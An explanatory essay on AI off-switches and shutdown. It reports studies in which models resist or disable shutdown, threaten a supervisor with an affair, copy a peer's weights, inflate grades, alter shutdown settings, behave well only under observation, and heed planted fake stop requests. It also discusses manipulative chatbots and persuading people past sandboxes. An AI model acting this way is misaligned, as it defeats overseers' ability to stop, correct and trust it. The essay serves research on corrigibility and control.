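Even in the third warehouse, the robot's score would benefit if the stop failed by accident, because the direct route would be worth 6 instead of 2. Everitt and colleagues use an older term, value of control, for what an agent could gain if it could set some part of the world itself. The robot's value of control over the stop is 4 points, the same gain that outweighed the extra steps earlier, and deleting routes doesn't reduce it.

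Value of control does not affect an agent's behaviour while the agent lacks the means to exercise that control. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, but this doesn't affect its moves if it can't cause the resignation. The software in Holtman's self-driving car is in a similar position with the switch behind the dashboard.

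The answer depends on what counts as a reason. Removing every action that affects the switch removes the agent's reason to choose one action over another because of the switch, but the goal is still easier to reach with the switch disabled. If somebody later fits the robot with an arm or moves the button next to a conveyor belt, the robot's choice of route will again affect whether it is stopped, and the incentive will return. To remove the value of control too, designers would have to change what the agent is trained to maximise, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes.

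Carey and colleagues also warn that an agent having no incentive to influence one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as a proxy for it. For an off-switch, the obvious proxy is the person who operates it.

### The person at the switch

Suppose the designers have barred every route that affects the button, but a 5-step route runs behind some shelves. The operator can't see the robot as well there and stops it only a quarter of the time. If the stop again comes after 2 steps, the route is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−2) = 3.25. That is more than the box route was worth, and the robot hasn't touched the button or anything connected to it.

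| Route | Steps | Chance that somebody stops the robot | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Over the button | 6 | 0% | 4 |
| Pushing the box onto the button | 7 | 0% | 3 |
| Behind the shelves | 5 | 25% | 3.25 |

The 8-step condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only routes that rule out a stop entirely. A route that halves the chance of a stop is better than the direct one if it takes no more than 6 steps.

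A more general model of the person's part comes from Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*. Their agent makes two decisions. The first may influence whether a human asks it to shut down, and the second determines whether it complies:

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The last item is the human's utility, a number that measures how well things turn out for that person. The agent may be maximising something quite different.

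The running example is a future, highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends interacting with it. Some people value these conversations, and others would be better off without them. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window and carry on if they do. A ban on opening new windows would prevent only the second kind of resistance.

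Carey and Everitt define three properties that together rule out both:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This has to hold even for requests that the human would not in fact make.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. Vigilance belongs to the human, but the agent's conduct can preserve or destroy it. A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary.
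- **Caution.** People can always shut the agent down without ending up worse off than a neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

An invented example shows why obedience is not enough. Suppose that continuing the conversations has a utility of −2 for a user and stopping them has a utility of 0. A vigilant user would ask the chatbot to stop. If the chatbot talks the user out of asking, vigilance fails and the user ends up with −2. The chatbot is still perfectly obedient, since it would have stopped on request.

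Suppose instead that the chatbot has gradually taken over the user's appointments and correspondence, so that losing it would have a utility of −5, while continuing still has a utility of −2. A vigilant user now lets it run, because −2 is better than −5. The chatbot is obedient and the user is vigilant, but the user is worse off than if the chatbot had never made itself indispensable. Caution rules this out by requiring that a shutdown never leave the user with a utility below zero.

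Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties gives the human non-negative expected utility. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which caution guarantees has non-negative expected utility.

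In one worked case, an agent follows every shutdown request it receives but manipulates the human beforehand, so the human sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they would have wanted. The human's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

In these terms, a ban on interfering with the off-switch can at most ensure obedience. The model allows for a switch that cuts the power directly, so the human's request takes effect whatever the agent's second decision would have been. Even this may not complete the shutdown, because Carey and Everitt count an agent as shut down only when any agents it has created have also shut down. The direct switch also does not affect the agent's first decision, which determines whether anyone uses the switch.

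Designers could try to extend the ban to that first decision, but they would need to specify which conversations to forbid. Obedience requires a definition of shutdown but doesn't depend on anyone's values, whereas vigilance and caution both refer to what is actually good for the human. A rule can forbid the chatbot to plead for its survival, but to forbid every conversation that keeps a user from asking for a shutdown they need, it would have to identify the users who need one. Carey and Everitt observe that designers who could specify a person's utility exactly could build an agent to maximise it directly, and would have much less need for the person's instructions.

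Their three properties also allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might still prefer to let it run. The properties are about control over shutdown and its consequences, so they are weaker on manipulation than Soares and colleagues' demand that an agent not try to manipulate its programmers at all.

### Machines for which a ban is enough

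These objections don't apply to bans on a sufficiently simple machine. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as a case where the nearest unblocked strategy poses no problem. If programmers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can check every other square and confirm that none works almost like the centre while falling outside the definition of the banned move.

A small warehouse is bigger than a noughts-and-crosses board, but a computer can still check every possible combination of positions and settings. On a ten-by-ten grid with one box, the robot can be in any of 100 cells, the box in any of the other 99, and the stop can be working or disabled, which makes 19,800 combinations. A shield would therefore block the box route as long as the designers' description of the warehouse included boxes that the robot can push onto the button.

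A second identical box raises the number of combinations to 970,200, and ten boxes raise it to about 3,000 trillion. But designers of a narrow machine can often avoid searching through them. If they put the button on a wall that neither the robot nor a box can reach, they know that no route affects it, however many boxes there are. They can also measure how often operators stop the robot on each permitted route, and remove the shelves if they turn out to hide the robot on one of them.

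Such a machine can affect the world in only a few ways, so its designers can trace each of them to the switch and the person who uses it. It doesn't talk to anybody, and losing it for an afternoon does little harm. Its obedience comes from its wiring, vigilance requires a clear view and an attentive operator, and caution is easy because the work is not very important. Many industrial machines probably fit this description.

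Carey and Everitt say that shutdown is simple for simple systems, where people can "just pull the plug". They say it becomes harder when a system runs an electricity network, because switching it off may be dangerous, or when it has handed its work to other agents, because switching it off may achieve nothing. The electricity example also shows that a system can be indispensable without having tried to be. Its operators gave it a job that makes a sudden shutdown risky, and restricting its actions will not change that.

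For richer domains, Arbital recommends an allowlist of conservative strategies. In the warehouse, the allowlist would permit only the direct route, so the box and the shelves would no longer matter. The chatbot is harder to restrict this way because its allowlist would have to specify acceptable conversations.

### Every useful sandbox has an opening

A sandbox can block many technical routes to the off-switch, but Conitzer points out that it has a limit however well it is engineered. An AI needs some interface with the outside world to be useful, and the sandbox can be no stronger than that interface allows. Even an AI that can exchange only text messages with people might get around the sandbox without breaking through it, by convincing someone with legitimate access to change the computer environment in which it runs.

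A sandbox with no interaction would avoid this, but Conitzer notes that it would be useless except for testing whether the AI can break out. He also considers a compromise in which people keep the sandbox sealed while the AI runs and look at its work only after shutting it down. This doesn't fully remove the problem, because the work might be designed to trick readers into restarting the AI outside the sandbox.

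How much this matters depends on what the AI can do with its interface. Persuading a competent administrator to weaken a safeguard takes an understanding of people that the delivery robot lacks, and the robot's interface could be as narrow as a light that turns green when a parcel has arrived. A general assistant has to send long, varied messages to people who act on its advice, because that is what they use it for. Its designers can make persuasion harder by shortening the messages, restricting the topics or having a second person review any change to the system, but the first two also make the assistant less useful.

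## Do current AI models obey when told not to block a shutdown?

Developers can't remove every action a general assistant could use to interfere with a shutdown, because it needs many of the same actions for its work, but they can tell it not to interfere. Several research groups have tested how well this works by leaving a model able to block or ignore a shutdown and counting how often it does so despite an instruction. The results indicate how well a ban can substitute for removing the action. They become outdated quickly, since the models tested in 2025 were several releases old by October 2026.

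### A shutdown notice in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a US research group. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, in 2026. Thorstad gives the following figures from that version.

Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, fetching each one by running a small program. Partway through, the model received a notice that the next use of this program would start a script that shut the model down. To comply, the model only had to run the program again. Schlatter and colleagues counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

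The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad is not surprised, because the user had told the models to finish a task and nothing suggested that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they told the models more clearly to let the shutdown happen even if it interfered with their current task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

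An instruction was therefore nearly enough to stop two of the three models from resisting shutdown, and its effect on the third depended on the wording. But even a 2 per cent rate of resistance is worse than an action mask achieves. An agent that received one shutdown notice a day and resisted at that rate would block about seven shutdowns a year.

Press reports of an earlier update made the models sound more alike. TRT World, relaying The Guardian, reported that Grok 4 and o3 both resisted "even under clarified instructions". In the 2026 figures, one of the two resisted in 2 per cent of runs and the other in most.

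### Wording the instruction more clearly

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several wordings. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as non-compliant unless the model immediately requested the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

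- **No instruction about shutdown.** Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs. In the others it tried, for example, to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown script.
- **A warning that a shutdown message might come and that the model must comply.** Compliance rose to 84 per cent. The other runs included harmless looks around the file system, but also attempts to rename a file or remove the script's permission to run.
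- **A statement that the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and that the model should keep requesting problems.** Compliance reached 100 per cent.

The reminder to keep requesting problems addressed a misunderstanding about what the user wanted. Gemini sometimes took no action at all, apparently because it treated stopping work as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of what looked like disobedience was a mistake.

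The team also told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it, and Gemini still complied every time. Gemini also complied every time when the team went back to the unclarified instructions but sent the shutdown order only after Gemini had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their runs too, under both clarified wordings and when the order came after the task.

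Google DeepMind concluded from this that the resistance came from a conflict between two instructions, to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown. If the models had a strong drive to survive, their resistance should have depended on the threat of deletion rather than on whether they had finished the maths. The team accepts that the models may still have a mild preference for survival.

Palisade's results point a little further in that direction. According to TRT World, the models it tested resisted more often when told they would "never run again". DeepMind's test may have hidden a weak preference of this kind, because it added the threat to an instruction that had already settled which order took priority.

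Palisade had also tried clearer wordings, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), but some resistance remained. When DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified wordings in its own test, they worked less well than DeepMind's. A model can therefore obey two instructions at different rates even when a person would probably read them as the same ban, and a designer can't tell in advance which one the model will follow every time.

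The perfect scores also don't rule out occasional failures. A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 500 runs the limit is about 0.6 per cent. DeepMind says that more runs might turn up failures, and that resistance could return in a modified test. It also didn't test Grok 4, which had been the least compliant of Palisade's three strongest models.

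### Does it matter why the model resists?

A commenter on DeepMind's report objected that ambiguity doesn't explain the models' behaviour. The commenter argued that the models recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with their task, and that current models merely give more weight to explicit instructions. If so, developers who add a sentence to the prompt for each unwanted behaviour face the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, with instructions instead of penalties.

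One of the investigators replied that a model might resist shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task, or because training had given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator thought the first explanation accounted for all the results but didn't rule out the second. The commenter answered that the first was already the worry, since the same reasoning applies to very many tasks.

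Choosing between giving an instruction and deleting an action doesn't require settling much of this dispute. The delivery robot drives over the button even though it has no wish to survive. However, the motive does affect how far a good test result will apply to other situations. If unclear priorities are the whole cause, careful wording should help wherever shutdown conflicts with a task. If the model also values its own survival, it may resist when no task is at stake and nobody has thought to write an instruction.

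*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for such a preference more directly, by examining how models judge replacement by a better successor. It reports that most models favoured self-preservation more than consistent reasoning would allow, especially when the successor was only slightly better. One of Anthropic's Sonnet models did so in just 3.5 per cent of cases. The benchmark measures models' statements about replacement, so it doesn't show that any would disobey an order.

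Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's experiment that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

1. Nothing harmful depended on whether the models in the experiment shut down.
2. It is a single study of a single task.
3. Once the models had an instruction to comply, most of the trouble came from one model out of thirteen.
4. DeepMind removed the behaviour in three models by explaining more clearly what to do.

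He adds that the behaviour also vanished when the models learned they were being shut down because a better system was replacing them. His claim goes slightly beyond what DeepMind tested, because those models had also received the clarified instruction.

His reasons count heavily against predicting widespread resistance, but they are less reassuring to someone who has to rely on an instruction for one particular system. The compliance of the other twelve models would have been little help to a developer who built on Grok 4 in 2025, and only testing could have shown the developer whether Grok 4 would obey.

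Thorstad also describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An instruction to leave the shutdown script alone would not have prohibited this threat, which targeted the supervisor rather than the script.

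Prompts may explain part of that result too. In research published in March 2026, Google DeepMind attributed such findings largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Without that language, the risk of sabotage or scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The prompts that businesses use almost never included it.

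### Telling newer models to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) covers more recent models and more ordinary work. The researchers cut off recordings of coding agents at some point, inserted a request to stop, and had the model under test respond. Some recordings came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of programming tasks, and others from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions.

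The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six versions of the request to stop, and ten positions in each recording. With seven models, this made 63,000 trials. One version only asked the agent to stop, while others mentioned an emergency in another system or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

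On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, but the rates differed widely between models. When Biyani and colleagues ran the two sets of programming tasks without the signature check and its accompanying instructions, non-compliance rose steeply for several models.

| Model | Did not stop, SWE-chat, with check | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, with check | Did not stop, Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
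|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. Nobody in authority had sent it, so the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the fakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fakes, but when it had no way to check, it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. Unlike a switch that cuts the power, a written shutdown request works only if the agent can tell who wrote it.

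The signature check did not prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check confirmed the request was genuine. Many of the models' explanations put the task first or mentioned work that was nearly finished. When a stop request mentioned the budget, Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some failures were less serious. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers labelled, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

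Open refusals were also uncommon in the programming tasks, where most models that disobeyed issued the next command. A monitor that looked only for open refusals would have missed most of the disobedience.

Biyani and colleagues point out that their test begins when the request arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the experiment measures obedience but not vigilance. The models also couldn't tamper with a switch, so the low rates for Grok 4.6 don't show that xAI has fixed what Palisade observed in Grok 4.

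### Models that recognise a test

A model may obey in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. This happened in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs with a warning, which were fewer. The suspicion accompanied disobedience in this experiment, but in other settings it could make a model behave better than it would in real use.

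Biyani and colleagues used real developers' sessions partly to make their test harder to recognise. They asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.79 for SWE-chat and at least 0.95 for the two sets of programming tasks. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests about as likely to be evaluations as real work. These estimates don't show whether the models under test recognised that they were being tested.

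The problem also affects the safety assessments that developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model showed less risky behaviour on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, but also remarked significantly more often that it was being evaluated, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also refers to the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents acted outside their authorised limits.

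### Protecting another model

An instruction about an agent's own shutdown may not cover the shutdown of other agents. In March 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley and Santa Cruz released *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Fortune (2026) describes as a working paper. Kahn reports that they gave seven models office tasks at a fictional company, where doing the task faithfully would lead to another model being shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, and according to Song the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal.

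In some tasks the model graded its peer's work, and a low grade led to the peer's shutdown. In others it managed files on a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All seven models protected the peer at significant rates, for example by inflating grades, changing the shutdown settings or copying the weights elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good working history with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical.

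Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown more often when a peer was present, in 31 per cent of trials on average, compared with 1 per cent when alone. A developer who tested the model only without a peer would have seen little cause for concern.

One case resembles the robot that pushes a box onto the button. The file task allowed Gemini 3 Pro to move only recently updated files, and the peer's weights were too old. The model made a copy with a new date, which met the rule, and moved that. An operating system that blocked all transfers of weight files would have stopped this, but somebody would have had to foresee that the model might try.

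*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and working relationship. The models again tended to protect peers, especially those they had worked well with. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had also got different values when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, possibly because Google had altered the model or its service. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the product behaves now.

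The replication also casts doubt on the idea that models are especially loyal to other AI systems. When the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the person about as much as the peer. Potter and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. The result for human employees fits the explanation about harm well, but neither team has established the cause.

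Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour of at least one model, Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead. Stating the same instruction more clearly might not help much in such cases.

The replication also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. Its combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. But copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A test that measured only the copying would have shown a large improvement, though one small model is weak evidence.

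## Why can designers not list the effects in advance?

Designers who restrict an agent have to predict the effects of the actions it can still take, including workarounds, such as when Gemini 3 Pro made a newly dated copy of an old file. They also have to predict the effects of the restriction itself, which can prevent useful behaviour and change how people act around the agent.

### Effects of the permitted actions

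*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that an agent's actions have in the open world in addition to the intended ones. The definition excludes breakdowns and deliberate attacks, so these effects occur while the agent is doing its job, perhaps as well as its information allows. Four obstacles make it hard to list such effects before release.

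One reason is that an agent can have too many possible sequences of actions to check. If it can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years.

A computer can often check situations instead of sequences of actions, because many sequences lead to the same situation. A robot with four moves has about a trillion 20-step sequences, but the ten-by-ten warehouse with one box had only 19,800 combinations of positions and settings. This method fails when the history matters. The same messages in a different order can leave a person with a different opinion, so a designer predicting a chatbot's influence can't treat the two conversations as the same situation.

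Even a computer with unlimited time can check only what somebody has described to it, and descriptions of the world leave things out. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose designers have carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. On the road, it drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people nearby. If the car is minimising travel time, this is the best thing it can do, because its model doesn't include pedestrians' dislike of being soaked.

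According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, side effects that don't prevent an agent from finishing its task are typically hard to identify at the design stage. Engineers would investigate a car that stalled in puddles because it would fail its tests, but a car that splashes people still arrives on time, so it could pass. The agent may not recognize the problem either. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall without having any information that people mind scratches.

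Describing an action completely is an old problem in AI research. The qualification problem is to list every condition an action needs to work, and the ramification problem is to list all its indirect consequences. Designers would also need to know which effects each user would object to, which varies between individuals and cultures.

The people around an agent also respond to it. In the delivery example, suppose warehouse workers discover that stopping the robot clears the corridor for their trolleys, and start stopping it more often. If the chance of a stop on the direct route rises from one half to three quarters, a 9-step route that disables the stop becomes worth taking, and the bans that were sufficient at the old rate no longer are.

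Markets can respond too. Software that buys whatever is cheap will raise the price if it buys enough. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, may change the tastes they are supposed to serve.

Finally, an agent may be used in conditions that differ from those its designers tested it in, a problem known as distributional shift. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. They say the problem emerged only after companies released such machines in Asia. Tests in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would probably not have revealed it.

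### Effects of the ban

A ban on touching the off-switch also stops the delivery robot from repairing it. If a cable behind the button comes loose and the button stops working, the robot could push the cable back in, but the ban forbids this. Soares and colleagues want a correctable agent to repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, so the ban prevents some behaviour that its designers should want. If a cable comes loose once a year and a technician checks it once a month, the button will be out of order for about two weeks a year.

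An exception for repairs is hard to write. Breaking the switch and repairing it can involve the same movements, such as opening a panel and moving a cable, so the rule has to depend on the result. A shield could permit any action that makes a broken stop work again. But to replace a worn button that still works, the robot would have to disconnect it for a minute, and a rule that the stop must always work forbids this. The robot also has no incentive to repair the stop, because the direct route is worth 6 points when the stop is broken and only 2 when it works.

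The designers could keep the ban and add a sensor that turns on a warning light when the cable comes loose. People would then find out about the fault whatever policy the robot had learned. The ban's side effect is easy to predict once somebody asks what will happen when the switch breaks.

Other side effects of restrictions appear only in use. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped because seagulls stood in the street and wouldn't move. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds and then drive on. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the rule matched what users wanted, but the cars lacked information about how birds behave.

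### When people work around a ban

Public policy offers better measurements of how a restriction can shift behaviour elsewhere. Taylor's *Bag leakage* (2019) examines bans on plastic carrier bags in California, using sales data that, according to Chicago Booth, covered 546 retailers. The bans eliminated 40 million pounds of carrier bags a year, but purchases of bin bags rose by 12 million pounds. Sales of small bin bags rose by 120 per cent, medium ones by 64 per cent and tall ones by 6 per cent. Before the bans, people reused 12 to 22 per cent of their carrier bags as bin bags, and many then bought bin bags instead.

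The bans still reduced plastic use by about 28 million pounds. But the increase in bin bags cancelled 30 per cent of the direct saving, so counting only carrier bags would overestimate the benefit.

Chicago's ban had a narrower definition. The Cato Institute explains that from 2015 the city prohibited single-use plastic bags less than 2.25 mils (thousandths of an inch) thick. Shops responded by giving away thicker ones, an example of the nearest unblocked strategy. In 2017 the city replaced the ban with a seven-cent tax on all disposable bags, including paper ones, which shops could not avoid by changing the thickness of their bags.

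In other cases it is harder to tell whether people worked around a restriction or what side effects it had, even after it has been in force for years. In 1989 Mexico City barred most drivers from using their cars on one weekday a week, based on the last digit of the number plate. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, found no evidence of cleaner air and some evidence that the number of vehicles had increased. A driver with two cars could drive every day, as the magazine *Resources* explains. But later research found only mixed evidence that households bought second cars for this reason. About half the published evaluations of such schemes in different cities report less pollution or congestion.

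The sociologist Robert K. Merton analysed such outcomes in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He identified five causes:

1. People don't know enough about the situation.
2. They make mistakes, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again.
3. They want the immediate result so much that they don't consider later ones.
4. Their basic values seem to require the action, whatever follows from it.
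5. A public prediction changes the behaviour it was about.

Merton did not regard all ignorance as carelessness, since investigating consequences takes time and effort that people also need for other things. He also warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are always undesirable. His third cause is a particular risk with off-switches, because designers worried about a robot disabling its switch may think carefully about every way it could do so and never ask who will repair the switch.

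### Is prediction impossible in principle?

These obstacles make prediction difficult, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that it is impossible in the case of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. Their proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

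The proof goes as follows:

1. Assume there is a procedure, Harm, that always determines correctly whether running a given program on given data will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program gets to the harmful part only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
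4. Applying Harm to the new program would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.

By the same argument, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will take the harmful step of disabling an off-switch.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem. If some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as its length. For example, a computer can always determine whether a program contains the text "stop.sh", but it can't determine for every program whether running it will change that file.

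These theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every program. They don't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and Alfonseca and colleagues make this point about the halting problem. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume it must be able to run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disputed this step within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers study particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers could also design a capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it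 to solve are not arbitrary.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they believe that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER concedes that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

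Whether the assumption holds depends on the system. The delivery robot doesn't need to run other people's programs. A coding agent with permission to run any Python program comes close to meeting it, except that its computer has limited memory and running time. No filter that reads each program before it runs could then judge every program correctly.

But designers don't always need an exact prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues define successful control as stopping a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. A control that also stops some harmless programs doesn't meet this definition, so their proof doesn't rule it out. A sandbox that keeps every program away from the off-switch works without predicting what any of them will do, but it also blocks useful access, including repairs.

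### Systems simple enough to check

Another way around the theorem is to build systems that people can verify. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. But they argue that designers can build an unlimited number of models that provably meet it by combining components and operations already proved safe.

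An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs, but this quickly becomes impractical as L grows. A 300-bit input, or about 37 characters of plain text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default. They consider defining "acceptable" the main difficulty in practice.

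An agent runs such a network in a loop, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues restore the guarantee by limiting the number of steps. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about correctable agents. No procedure can verify every possible agent over an unlimited future, but checking a fixed number of interactions is feasible, though the result covers only those interactions.

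Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check of this kind applies to one fixed system. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after the next change. He concludes that an algorithm can produce a lasting safety certificate only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. This is again a result about all systems, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular kind of change. Designers can also require a new check after each change, although this slows development and each check may be difficult.

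Even particular programs can be hard to analyze. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated this with the "busy beaver" problem, which concerns Turing machines, minimal model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The aim is to find the machine with a given number of internal states that does the most before stopping. When their paper was written, about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved.

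*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since resolved those machines with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. The researchers had no universal method, so they combined several methods that each handled a large family of machines, and they proved thirteen machines individually.

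This supports CSER's point that people can settle particular cases without a universal procedure. But doing so can take a lot of work. With two symbols and five states, each machine has a table of just ten entries, yet people had been working on the problem since the 1980s. Some six-state machines remain unresolved, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that they are mathematically hard. Even a small program can be hard to verify, so designers who want proofs have to choose a structure that makes proofs possible.

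### What designers can find out beforehand

Designers who can't prove that a system is safe can still look for problems systematically. In a hazard analysis, engineers go through a system's parts or actions and ask how each could lead to harm. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they ask what happens if the system performs an action, doesn't perform it, performs it at the wrong time, or stops it too late or too soon. If engineers ask what happens when the robot doesn't touch its off-switch, they are likely to think of repairs.

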